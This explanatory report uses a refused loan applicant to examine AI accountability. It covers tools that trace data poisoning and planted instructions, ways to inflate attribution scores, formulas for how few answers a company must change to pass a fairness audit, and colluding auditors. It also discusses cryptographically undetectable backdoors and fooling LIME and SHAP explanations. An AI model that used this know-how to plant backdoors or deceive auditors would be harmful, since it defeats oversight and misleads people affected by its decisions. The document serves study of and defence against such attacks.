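CodeTracer, a tool by Gao, Quan and colleagues, starts from dangerous code that the model suggested. A language model describes what makes the code unsafe, a search picks the 500 most similar files from the fine-tuning data (the examples used to adapt a general model to a particular job), and the language model compares each file with the description. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. One investigation took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

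### What must still exist

| Tool | What it traces | What the investigator must have | Results in its developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | Training examples | The model, all its training data and one known mistake | Precision at least 98.4%, recall at least 96.8% |
| RAGForensics | Documents in a store | The store, the question and the wrong answer | Missed up to 3.2%, wrongly flagged up to 2.7% |
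| TracLLM | Passages in one input | The full input, the output and the model | Precision 94–98%, recall 77–84%, with five planted instructions |
| CodeTracer | Files used for fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data, the prompt and the bad suggestion | Missed up to 3%, wrongly flagged 25 to 72 of 80,000 |

If the bank has deleted its training data, investigators can't use Poison Forensics, because every step requires the data. They could still examine the model itself with an older method, Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. It worked well on simple backdoors when Shan and colleagues tested it, but it found nothing when the trigger was a pair of glasses or when the model screened software for malware. It wouldn't help with the invented couriers, who have no trigger.

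Some tracing methods also need the gradients, which record how the training data changed the parameters at each step. Gao, Quan and colleagues point out that companies training large models typically don't keep these, so they designed CodeTracer to work without them. Poison Forensics doesn't need saved gradients either, because it calculates what it needs from the finished model, but the investigator must have the version that made the mistake. If the bank has retrained its model every month since the courier applied and kept only the latest version, the investigator won't have the one that scored her.

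Document stores change even faster. If someone deleted a planted page the day before the investigation started, RAGForensics would have nothing to flag, and the system would now answer the question correctly. The investigator would know that something had changed but not what. A saved copy of the documents the system retrieved for the original answer would solve the problem.

TracLLM needs the exact input the model read. The loan officer's summary is not enough, and neither is a scan of the printed bank statement, because white text doesn't show up on paper. The tool also reruns the model many times. It works with a provider's hosted model that returns text without probabilities, but not with one the provider has withdrawn. Whether any of this material still exists months later depends mostly on record-keeping rules and the cost of storage.

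### Attack or ordinary mistake?

All of these tools assume that something went wrong, and two of them include a test for whether poisoning was the reason. In Poison Forensics, the test is the first round of clustering. If poisoned data caused the mistake, the model can unlearn one of the two clusters of training data without losing confidence in the wrong answer. An ordinary mistake, or an evasion attack on a sound model, depends on fine details of everything the model learned, so unlearning either cluster lowers that confidence. Shan and colleagues tested this on roughly 2,500 mistakes unrelated to poisoning, and the tool attributed none of them to the training data.

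Most of those 2,500 mistakes, however, came from evasion attacks, so ruling out poisoning doesn't rule out an attack. If the owner of the comparison website had changed the courier's 25 months to 23, the tool would correctly find no poisoning in the training data, and a careless reader of its report might conclude that nobody had interfered.

RAGForensics uses a simpler test, in which the investigator removes every flagged document and asks the model the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the documents didn't cause it, and the model probably learned something false in training.

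Neither tool can detect intent. RAGForensics instructs its language model to ignore whether a document is correct and consider only whether it pushes towards the reported answer. An outdated page about lending rules, written in good faith, would meet that description as well as a planted one. Poison Forensics could also identify records garbled in a failed import as the suspect cluster. Wang and colleagues illustrate what TracLLM can trace with an incident in which Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The cause was a joke on Reddit, posted by someone who wasn't attacking anyone.

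It may not be clear that the model made a mistake. When a model labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, anyone can see the error. But because the bank refused the courier, it will never find out whether she would have repaid, and even a repaid loan wouldn't prove that an 11% estimate was too high. To show that the model is too harsh on applicants like her, an investigator would need a large group of them, and the question would then no longer be only about the decision in her case.

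### Thirty-nine innocent names

Even when a tool wrongly flags very few clean files, most of the files it flags can be clean, as one test of CodeTracer shows. The data contained 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones. The tool found nearly all of the planted files and wrongly flagged 40 clean ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Gao, Quan and colleagues report the error rate as 0.00, which is accurate to two decimal places, since the tool wrongly flagged one clean file in 2,000.

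Now suppose the investigator wants to accuse people. Say 1,000 honest contributors wrote 80 files each, and two dishonest ones slipped in ten files each. If the 40 false alarms are spread at random, they implicate about 39 different honest contributors. The investigator then has a list of about 41 names, of whom 39, or 95%, did nothing wrong. Someone who knows only that the tool clears 1,999 of every 2,000 clean files could easily mistake a place on that list for near-proof of guilt.

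Counting each person's flagged files helps a lot. The two dishonest contributors have about ten each, while almost all of the honest ones have only one. If the investigator accuses only people with three or more, the chance of accusing any honest contributor is about one in a hundred.

That calculation assumes that false alarms are random, and they probably aren't. CodeTracer looks for files with the same unsafe pattern as the bad suggestion, and many honest programmers write unsafe code out of habit, so one of them could collect ten flags. At the bank, a broker that specialises in self-employed applicants might supply many genuine defaulters and look guilty for the same reason. A careful attacker could open 20 accounts and contribute one file from each, so that every account has one flag, like the 39 honest people.

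Deleting 40 good files out of 80,000 does little harm, and when the researchers removed everything CodeTracer had flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. So a company can reasonably use the flagged list to clean its data, even though the list would be far too weak as evidence for ending a supplier's contract, let alone reporting someone to the police.

### Steering the scores

In federated learning, organisations train a model together without pooling their records. Each participant trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. Hospitals might do this to keep patient files private. Since nobody can inspect anyone else's data, the server may score how much each participant's changes improved the model, and the group can use the scores to divide money or decide who stays.

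*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant can inflate its score. In the experiments, one of ten participants added a small amount of artificial data to its training to cover categories missing from its real data. In the most striking case, its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, and it moved from last place to second. In the other eight combinations of dataset and model, it moved from last to between fourth and seventh.

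The model's accuracy mostly stayed close to its earlier level, so checking performance wouldn't expose the attack, although in one case accuracy fell by more than four percentage points. A standard defence that discards unusual contributions caught the cheating participant less often than picking one at random would have.

In some of the experiments the participant's artificial data improved the model, once by seven points, so the participant arguably earned its higher score. But a hospital consortium that pays for contributions presumably wants to pay for real patients' records, and the score doesn't show whether records are real or invented.

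These scores measure credit, while an investigator is looking for blame, so the experiment doesn't directly refute a tool like Poison Forensics. But it matters when a group treats a low score as a sign of bad data. A participant with something to hide can then raise its own score to look trustworthy, which makes most of the honest participants look worse because the shares add up to 100%. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) also describes attacks designed to lower a chosen victim's score. Scores for individual training examples are vulnerable too. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) manipulated a measure of how much a model depends on a particular example, with access only to the model's outputs.

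### From bad data to a person

An attacker can also use traceback to frame someone. The search starts from a reported mistake, so whoever reports it has some control over the result. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could construct a mistake that leads their tool to blame an innocent data provider. They expect this to be difficult, since the attacker would need access to the training data, but they didn't test it. CodeTracer and RAGOrigin assume that users report mistakes honestly. Shan's team and CodeTracer's developers recommend that a person review the result before anyone acts on it.

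Even a correct result identifies only rows, files or documents. To trace these to a supplier, the investigator needs records of where each item came from. Shan and colleagues say that anyone relying on those records must be confident that they are accurate and that nobody could have altered them, which they describe as an open problem.

A recent study of deliberate poisoning on the open web shows why such records matter. Some opponents of AI run tools that feed endless generated pages, or subtly wrong text and code, to the programs that collect training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers of language models use. One page had also reached FineWeb, a ready-made training dataset. Two-thirds of the code samples from one tool contained errors, yet 93.6%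 of them passed a typical filter for training data, compared with 95% of genuine code.

The researchers knew which web addresses to look up because people had disclosed them on Reddit. Someone who poisons data in secret won't disclose the address. Even when investigators know the address, several people could be to blame, including the programmer who released the tool, the website owner who switched it on, and perhaps the developer who trained on the data without checking it.

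In the courier's case, suppose the investigator has somehow identified the 90 invented rows, and the bank's records show that they came in the broker's file. The broker's employee may have written them. Somebody may have broken into the broker's systems, or planted false records where the broker would collect them. Someone at the bank may have added the rows after delivery and left the broker's name on them. All four possibilities leave identical rows in the training data, so no analysis of the model will show which one happened.

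Ordinary detective work might show who added the 90 rows. If the broker kept its own copy of the file and the rows aren't in it, suspicion shifts to the bank. If they are, investigators would next check who at the broker had access to the file and where the rows came from before they reached it. Those records belong to the broker, which has its own reasons to be careful about what it hands over.

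## Can an audit be trusted when the audited company can change the answers?

An auditor depends on the bank much as an investigator depends on the broker, because the bank supplies the answers the auditor is supposed to check. If the bank can guess the questions, it can prepare for them.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had done something similar in Japan. The report, which also ran in Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), drew on internal company documents. In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of scam advertisements, and Meta feared they would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It realised that they were judging its progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms.

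Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users of the library searched for most. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and then none for four days in a row. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't introduce the rule. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

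Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that this was not misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platform. Removing the ads did some good. But search results reflect the whole platform only if they are a fair sample of all the ads, and they stopped being one when Meta cleaned up the searches it expected regulators to run. Meta staff wrote that they wanted problem ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

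In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam ads breaches the Digital Services Act, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The Commission wants better verification of advertisers, according to Abdullahi's *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Meta had tried to avoid this measure in Japan.

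### Two changed answers

In a black-box fairness audit, the auditor sends the company a collection of inputs, called the audit set, and sees only the decisions that come back. The auditor then compares how different groups fared. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the favourable decision. For loans to men and women:

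gap = (men approved ÷ men in the audit set) − (women approved ÷ women in the audit set)

The company passes if the gap, in either direction, is no larger than a tolerance the auditor has set. The measure doesn't account for who would have repaid, so a gap doesn't prove discrimination. An auditor needs only the decisions to calculate it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that this also makes it the easiest fairness measure to fake.

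Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few answers a company has to change to pass an audit. Suppose the regulator sends the bank 400 applications, half from men and half from women, and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points between their approval rates. The bank's model approves 110 of the 200 men (55%) and 98 of the 200 women (49%), a gap of 6 points, so the bank should fail. Before it returns the answers, it changes two of the women's refusals to approvals. Women's approval rate is now 50%, the gap is 5 points, and the bank passes, although its model still treats real applicants as before.

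In general, the company has to change at least this many answers, rounded up:

changes = (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

In a group of 200 applicants, moving the approval rate by one percentage point takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changed answers. Cheating gets easier when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from a minority, each changed answer would move the minority's approval rate by 2.5 points, and the bank could hide 5 points of disparity with two changes instead of the ten it would need with two equal groups.

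Auditors can fight back with canaries, which are questions whose true answers they already know from another source. If the company's answer to a canary differs from the known one, the auditor has caught it. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of this as

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where *n* is the number of questions, *m* the number of changed answers, *k* the number of canaries and *q* the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary. With two changes in 400 answers, and five canaries that each go unrecognised 80% of the time, the probability is about 2%. The auditor would need 173 canaries for an even chance.

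Canaries are also hard to obtain. Godinot and colleagues suggest paying people to label examples, or putting questions to the company's public service. Paid labellers can say who they think deserves a loan, but a mismatch would only show that the model's decisions differ from their opinions. The courier's refusal letter would make a better canary, since it records what the deployed model decided. But the bank has a record of that decision too, so it could look up every audit question in its files and answer truthfully whenever it found a match. The 80% therefore seems optimistic for a lender.

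### Hiding the questions

The easiest trick works because the bank knows which 400 answers matter. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides this from the bank. The auditor and the bank first agree on a much larger candidate set, say 2,000 applications that resemble the bank's real ones. The bank runs its model on all 2,000, stores the answers in a table, and sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the table. The digest reveals none of the answers, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to them.

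Next the auditor picks 400 of the 2,000 at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one. For each answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 at the wanted position and 0s everywhere else. The bank's computer multiplies the table by this list, and the zeros cancel everything except the wanted answer. The list and the result both stay encrypted, so the bank cannot tell which answer was fetched. The auditor decrypts each result, checks it against the digest and works out the gap from the 400 answers as usual.

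The bank reveals no more than in an ordinary audit, since the auditor still sees only 400 answers. This matters to a company that treats its model as a trade secret. The method takes little computing time. Fetching an entry from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took roughly a millisecond.

The bank can still cheat, but it now has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set and leave a margin for bad luck, since a random 400 may show a larger gap than the full 2,000. Godinot and colleagues prove that this many changes are enough:

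changes = (true gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the candidate set

The margin depends on how sure the bank wants to be of passing and on the size of the smaller group in the audit set. For 95% certainty and 200 people per group, it is √(2 ln 80 ÷ 200), or about 0.209. In the running example, the bank therefore changes 220 answers (about 0.219 × 1,000, rounded up), or 11% of the table. With the same five canaries, the chance that the bank is caught rises from 2% to about 37%.

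They then applied the formulas to three datasets: credit card clients who may default, defendants scored by the American tool COMPAS for their risk of reoffending, and Twitter posts that may contain hate speech. They trained their own model on each and calculated what a company would have to do to hide half of its gap. The table gives four of their seven results, all for audits with 50 canaries.

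| Data and groups | True gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden questions | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 points | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.9 points | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

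Detection works best on COMPAS, which has the most disparity to hide. Manipulation is very hard to detect in the hate-speech audit, even with 18,225 questions, because the gap is tiny and the smallest language group makes up only 8% of the posts, so changing a few answers has a large effect on the measured gap. Godinot and colleagues recommend candidate sets with a reasonable number of people from every group, and sampling that keeps the groups balanced. This is sound advice, but an auditor may not find enough realistic applications from a small minority.

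### What the 37% depends on

A program can falsify 220 answers as easily as two, so the number of changes matters only because it raises the risk of hitting a canary. That risk depends on the share of answers the bank changes. Of the 220 changes, only ten hide the extra point of disparity, and the other 210 are a safety margin. Ten changes in 2,000 answers are the same share as two in 400, so a bank willing to risk failing the audit could make only those ten, pass about half the time, and run the same 2% risk of hitting a canary as in an ordinary audit.

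A more careful bank doesn't need to make all 220 changes either. Godinot and colleagues plot 220 as a lower bound on the changes required, but they prove only that it is sufficient. Their proof uses a worst-case inequality that overstates how much samples usually vary. Under the normal approximation, about 84 changes would give the same 95% certainty when approval rates are near 50%. Five canaries would then catch the bank about 16% of the time, which is still eight times the 2% rate but less than half the 37% rate.

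The 37% also depends on the regulator letting approval rates differ by at least 21 points. To use a margin of 21 points, the bank has to bring its gap 21 points below the tolerance, which is impossible if the tolerance is 5. With a tolerance of 5 points and 400 questions, even a perfectly fair bank would fail about one audit in four through sampling error alone.

The same problem affects the results on real data. In all seven tests the tolerance was smaller than the margin, so the formula had no valid answer. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and in such cases they count the changes needed to remove the whole gap from the candidate set. The table therefore compares a company that hides half of its gap in an ordinary audit with one that hides all of it when the questions are secret. Hiding twice as much of the gap means changing twice the share of answers, which is why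 detection roughly doubles.

A larger audit would reduce the sampling error, but it would also reduce the margin and the protocol's advantage. With 40,000 questions instead of 400, the margin falls from 21 points to 2. Secret questions help most when an auditor can ask only a few, which is also when the estimate of the gap is least precise.

Even a perfect score on the secret questions would not show that the bank uses the same model on its customers. The digest proves that the answers came from the table, but the bank could have filled the table using a gentler model that it keeps for audits. Only the canaries connect the table to real decisions. An auditor might wait until the bank has committed to its answers and then send some of the same applications through the bank's website. But the bank knows all 2,000 candidates and could recognise them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that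 a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, would solve part of this problem.

A company can change the answers to an audit without intending to deceive. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice.

### What the auditor already knows

An auditor who knows roughly what honest answers look like can check the company's answers against that expectation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this knowledge the auditor's prior. It might come from a public dataset, a similar model, or cases the auditor has labelled independently.

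They first show that a prior is useless if the company knows it. The company can search for answers that are both fair enough to pass and close enough to the auditor's expectations to look honest. Such answers always exist under their assumptions, because otherwise the auditor could have condemned the company without an audit. A regulator who tests lenders on a well-known public dataset therefore gets little protection against manipulated answers.

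An auditor with a private set of labelled cases can measure how often the company's answers differ from the labels, and accuse it of cheating if the rate is above some limit. The limit is hard to set because even an honest company's model makes mistakes. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set it at the error rate of the best model they could train on the same task.

They tested this on census records from Minnesota, where the model predicts whether someone has a job, and on photographs of celebrities, where it predicts features such as a smile. A company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points, depending on the task. When they increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap a company could hide fell to zero for smiles, because good models agree about who is smiling and a falsified answer stands out. In the other three settings, a company could still hide some of the gap at every audit size they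 tried.

Lending looks more like the difficult settings. The credit card model that Godinot and colleagues trained was right 82% of the time, so an honest company using it would get about 72 of 400 answers wrong, give or take eight. Two more wrong answers wouldn't raise suspicion. The auditor would also struggle to collect labels for the people a bank refused.

The method also cannot detect a cheat if the auditor's own labels show no gap between the groups, because the falsified answers then look like what the auditor expects. It works better when the labels are unequal. But if men in the auditor's records repaid more often than women, a model with equal approval rates would look suspicious, even though it might belong to an honest bank that had decided to treat the groups equally. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that an honest company always falls within the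 prior, but a regulator couldn't simply assume that.

The experiments simulated cheating with standard algorithms for repairing unfair models. Faking an audit and repairing a model both involve finding fair answers that differ as little as possible from the original ones, so a company able to fake its audit this well could apply the same method to its real decisions. It might choose not to because the repair costs money, for example if it means lending to people the model rates as risky, while faking the audit costs nothing unless the auditor notices.

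### Auditors who lie

So far the auditor has been honest, but an auditor might also be secretly helping the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies audits of language models in which several organisations share the work. A single auditor may not have enough realistic cases, while hospitals, employers and charities each have some that they can't show to anyone else. Each organisation puts its own cases to the model and reports only four numbers: how many cases it had from each of two groups, and how many in each group got the favourable answer. The gap between the groups across all the cases can then be calculated from the totals.

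Nobody can check the numbers an auditor reports, because nobody else sees the cases behind them. In one test, a model that flags toxic comments had a gap of 23 points between comments mentioning Christians and comments mentioning Muslims, when the audit allowed only 5. If each auditor reported once, two liars among 22 auditors were enough to make the model pass. Splitting the reports into 150 rounds, with a fixed number of cases in each, limits how much a liar can add at a time. Without further protection, though, a single liar still got the model to pass after about 80% of the rounds.

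Discarding the most extreme reports would make the audit less representative, because a hospital with unusual patients may honestly report unusual numbers. Biswas and colleagues instead give a report less weight the further it departs from the same auditor's earlier ones, down to a minimum of 1/81. An honest auditor draws its cases at random from the same collection in every round, so its numbers should stay roughly stable, while a dishonest one that keeps adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's will be inconsistent.

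They tested the method on models that guess people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 liars. Without a defence, the liars got an unfair model through in 97% of the audits. Taking the median of the auditors' figures reduced this to 24%, and the new method reduced it to 3%. The remaining failures all involved a model whose gap was 6 points, barely over the limit, which passed one audit in five when 19 of the 39 auditors were liars.

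The liars in these experiments adjusted their numbers every round. A liar who invented a set of figures at the start and repeated it would be more consistent over time than the honest auditors, whose samples vary by chance. Biswas and colleagues reply that a steady liar can't react to the others' reports. That is a handicap, but a liar who works with the company can learn the size of the true gap in advance and may have little need to react. Biswas and colleagues also assume that the liars don't coordinate, which seems doubtful if the same company is paying them.

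More important for the bank's case, they assume that the company answers auditors the same way it answers everyone else. That is plausible for a language model with millions of users, since a hospital's questions look like any other customer's. Sharing the work helps here, because many small auditors are harder to spot than one regulator who announces an audit. But a bank knows the name of every applicant, so it could still recognise most of the auditors' questions and change its answers.

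### Backdoors that pass every test

Even if the bank is honest, the vendor that trained its model may not be. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. Their example is a bank whose dishonest vendor sells applicants small changes to their details, much like the amounts ending in 37, that guarantee approval.

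Passing every test therefore doesn't prove that a model is clean, although the auditor can still learn a lot from a good result about how the model treats ordinary applicants. A fairness audit wouldn't help either, because a handful of fraudulent approvals barely changes the approval rate of any large group. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk.

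The fraud might still be discovered in other ways. Accomplices who borrow and don't repay leave defaults on the bank's books, and an investigator could ask why so many of the defaulters had excellent scores. The proof covers only what a tester can learn from the model, so it doesn't rule out evidence from bank accounts, emails or an accomplice's testimony.

Its reach also depends on who the attacker is. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned training data can't hide a backdoor this well. Training on the poisoned data teaches the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with the same kind of examples could teach another model to recognise it too. Any trigger too complicated for the defender to learn would also be too complicated for the attacker to plant. In tests on four language models,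 Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

In the bank's case, this makes the vendor's engineer more dangerous than the broker's employee, because the engineer controls the training. But to use the method, the defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. A bank that doesn't suspect anything won't have those examples, so the method is more useful after an incident, when investigators already have many fraudulent applications and want to know what they have in common.

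It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. If the correct score rises or falls in a straight line with each fact about the applicant, the bank could score the courier by inventing two random applicants whose details lie on one straight line with hers. It would ask the model to score only the invented applicants, then extend the line through their scores to find hers. It would repeat this with other invented pairs and take the median of the results.

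The model never receives the real application, so an amount ending in 37 can't set off the backdoor. The invented applicants will rarely contain the trigger by chance, and an occasional bad score has little effect on the median. The bank doesn't need to look inside the model or know whether anything is wrong with it.

The proof covers only fairly simple relationships, such as straight lines, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. In the basic version for straight lines, the model must be far more accurate than the answer the bank wants, because extending the line magnifies errors. With 20 facts about each applicant, the model's scores would usually have to be 400 times more precise than the final result. A later version in the same paper needs less precision but assumes that the noise in the true scores is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues call the results preliminary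 evidence that such methods could one day protect real systems.

A lender would have trouble meeting these conditions. Debt may matter a lot for a customer with a low income and hardly at all for one with a high income. Banks often buy a complicated model because a linear one fits their customers badly.

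## Can the explanation given to an affected person be trusted?

The courier will probably never see an audit of the bank's model, so she must base her appeal on the reasons in her refusal letter. If the letter blames her debts and that reason is false, she will collect evidence about the wrong thing. If the bank gives a true reason that rests on 90 invented couriers, she will have little to argue with, because everything in her own file is correct.

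### What the bank has to tell her

In the European Union, an affected person's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

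The bank might reply that its loan officer made the decision, since the officer is allowed to overrule the score. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) weakened that argument in 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an agency's automated score itself counts as a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The courier's bank calculates its own scores, so she would have to argue by analogy, but the fact that officers rarely overrule the model would help her.

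In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

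A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data are given the same value. The agency was also to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check all this.

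The CJEU instead requires a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person understands which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. For credit scoring, a national court may accept an account of how far the result would have changed with different data. A complex model doesn't excuse a company from explaining. If the Vienna court confirms that the agency's two results differed, the agency must explain the difference too.

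This makes a false explanation unlawful but doesn't give the woman a way to detect one. If a company believes that some of the information is a trade secret or concerns other people, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded trade secrets from the right of access. The authority or court can therefore check information that the woman can't see, but usually only after she has complained and persisted. An Austrian court had already found in her favour in October 2019, more than five years before this ruling. She also had an advantage that the courier may lack, because a very good score clearly didn't fit a refusal.

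### Newer rights and their dates

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it would still apply even though a loan officer took part in the refusal. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, and it does not include a human review. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association, the high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud.

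It is unclear whether the courier can use this right yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave its starting date as 2 August 2026, when most of the act began to apply. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and for lending they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a different chapter, and the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not change that chapter's date. One could argue either that the right exists now or that it has nothing to apply to until the classification rules start. The same law exempts systems in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that does not significantly redesign its model might stay outside these rules for years.

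The GDPR may also change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, and the digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the current Article 22 still applies for now.

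In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Lenders either send the reasons with the refusal, in an adverse-action notice, or supply them on request. Lenders have this duty however much of the decision was automated, but the act doesn't entitle applicants to have a person reconsider the decision.

### How LIME and SHAP find reasons

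The bank can't give reasons until it knows which factors affected the score, and many credit models are too complicated for anyone to tell by inspecting them. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate each factor's influence by having the model score altered copies of the applicant's file and comparing the results.

LIME changes the details in the file at random, by small amounts, to make many copies. It then looks for a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few facts, that comes close to the model's scores on those copies. Copies that resemble the real file count for more. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, give the weight of each copy as

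weight = exp(−distance² ÷ σ²)

where *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance *σ* counts for 37% as much as the original, and one twice as far away for about 2%. Suppose the formula shows that every €1,000 of debt adds half a point to the courier's estimated risk of default. The bank could then tell her that debt matters, and by how much. It should be more careful about telling her that €6,000 less debt would have brought her from 11% to the 8% limit, because the formula is reliable only close to her actual file. To find that out, the bank should change the debt figure and run the model again.

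SHAP estimates how much each fact contributed to an applicant's score by replacing some of her facts with typical values and comparing the results. Suppose a typical applicant scores 6%, an otherwise typical courier scores 10%, an otherwise typical applicant with this courier's debts scores 8%, and one with both scores 11%, as she did. Her trade adds 4 points if SHAP puts it in first (6 to 10) and 3 points if it goes in after the debts (8 to 11), so SHAP credits it with the average, 3.5 points. Her debts add 2 points or 1, which averages 1.5. The two contributions add up to 5 points, the whole difference between her score and the typical applicant's. With 20 facts there are over a million combinations, so in practice the software tries a sample of them.

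The result depends on who counts as typical. If the bank compared her with a typical courier, who scores 10%, her trade would contribute nothing and her debts one point. The bank could then truthfully write, without any tampering, that only her debts raised her score. A bank that explains refusals this way should at least tell applicants whom it compared them with.

### A false explanation

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows, using criminal-justice and credit data, that a biased model can be made to look innocuous in the explanations both methods produce.

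Suppose the bank had bought its scoring model instead of building it, and the seller had made it mark women down. The bank's staff run SHAP in good faith and write to the courier that her debts were the main reason for the refusal. She pays off €3,000, applies again, and is refused again. She would have received the same letter if the bank had built the model itself and known about the bias, so she can't tell from the letter whether the bank was lying or had been deceived by the seller.

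She would do better with the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, which tells her what would have changed the result. If the bank writes that she would have got the loan with €6,000 less debt, a regulator could test that claim by having the bank score her file again with only that figure changed. The bank might still treat a test differently from a real application, as it could in an audit, but if she paid off the €6,000 and the bank refused her again, it would be contradicting its own letter.

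Chauhan and colleagues tried to make explanations harder to fake. They first repeated the 2020 experiment on the COMPAS data, which covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in Slack and colleagues' version. The model they tested was biased by race, so a sound explanation should name race as the most important factor. They varied how well the attack worked, on a scale from 0 to 1, and noted when each explanation method stopped naming race.

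LIME resisted until the attack reached about 0.7, and above 0.8 it was easy to fool. SHAP began to go wrong at about 0.45 but got worse gradually, and only a very accurate attack fooled it completely. Because the two methods failed in different ways, the researchers combined them into SHLIME, which multiplies each fact's LIME value by its SHAP value. SHLIME kept an explanation accuracy above 0.8 until the attack reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually.

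This is an improvement against a mediocre attack, but an attacker has no reason to stop at 0.75, and SHLIME also gets worse beyond that point. The attacks in the experiment were built to fool LIME or SHAP, not the combination. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they didn't check whether SHLIME matches the older methods at explaining models that aren't built to deceive. They tested it only on COMPAS, so its performance on loan data is unknown.

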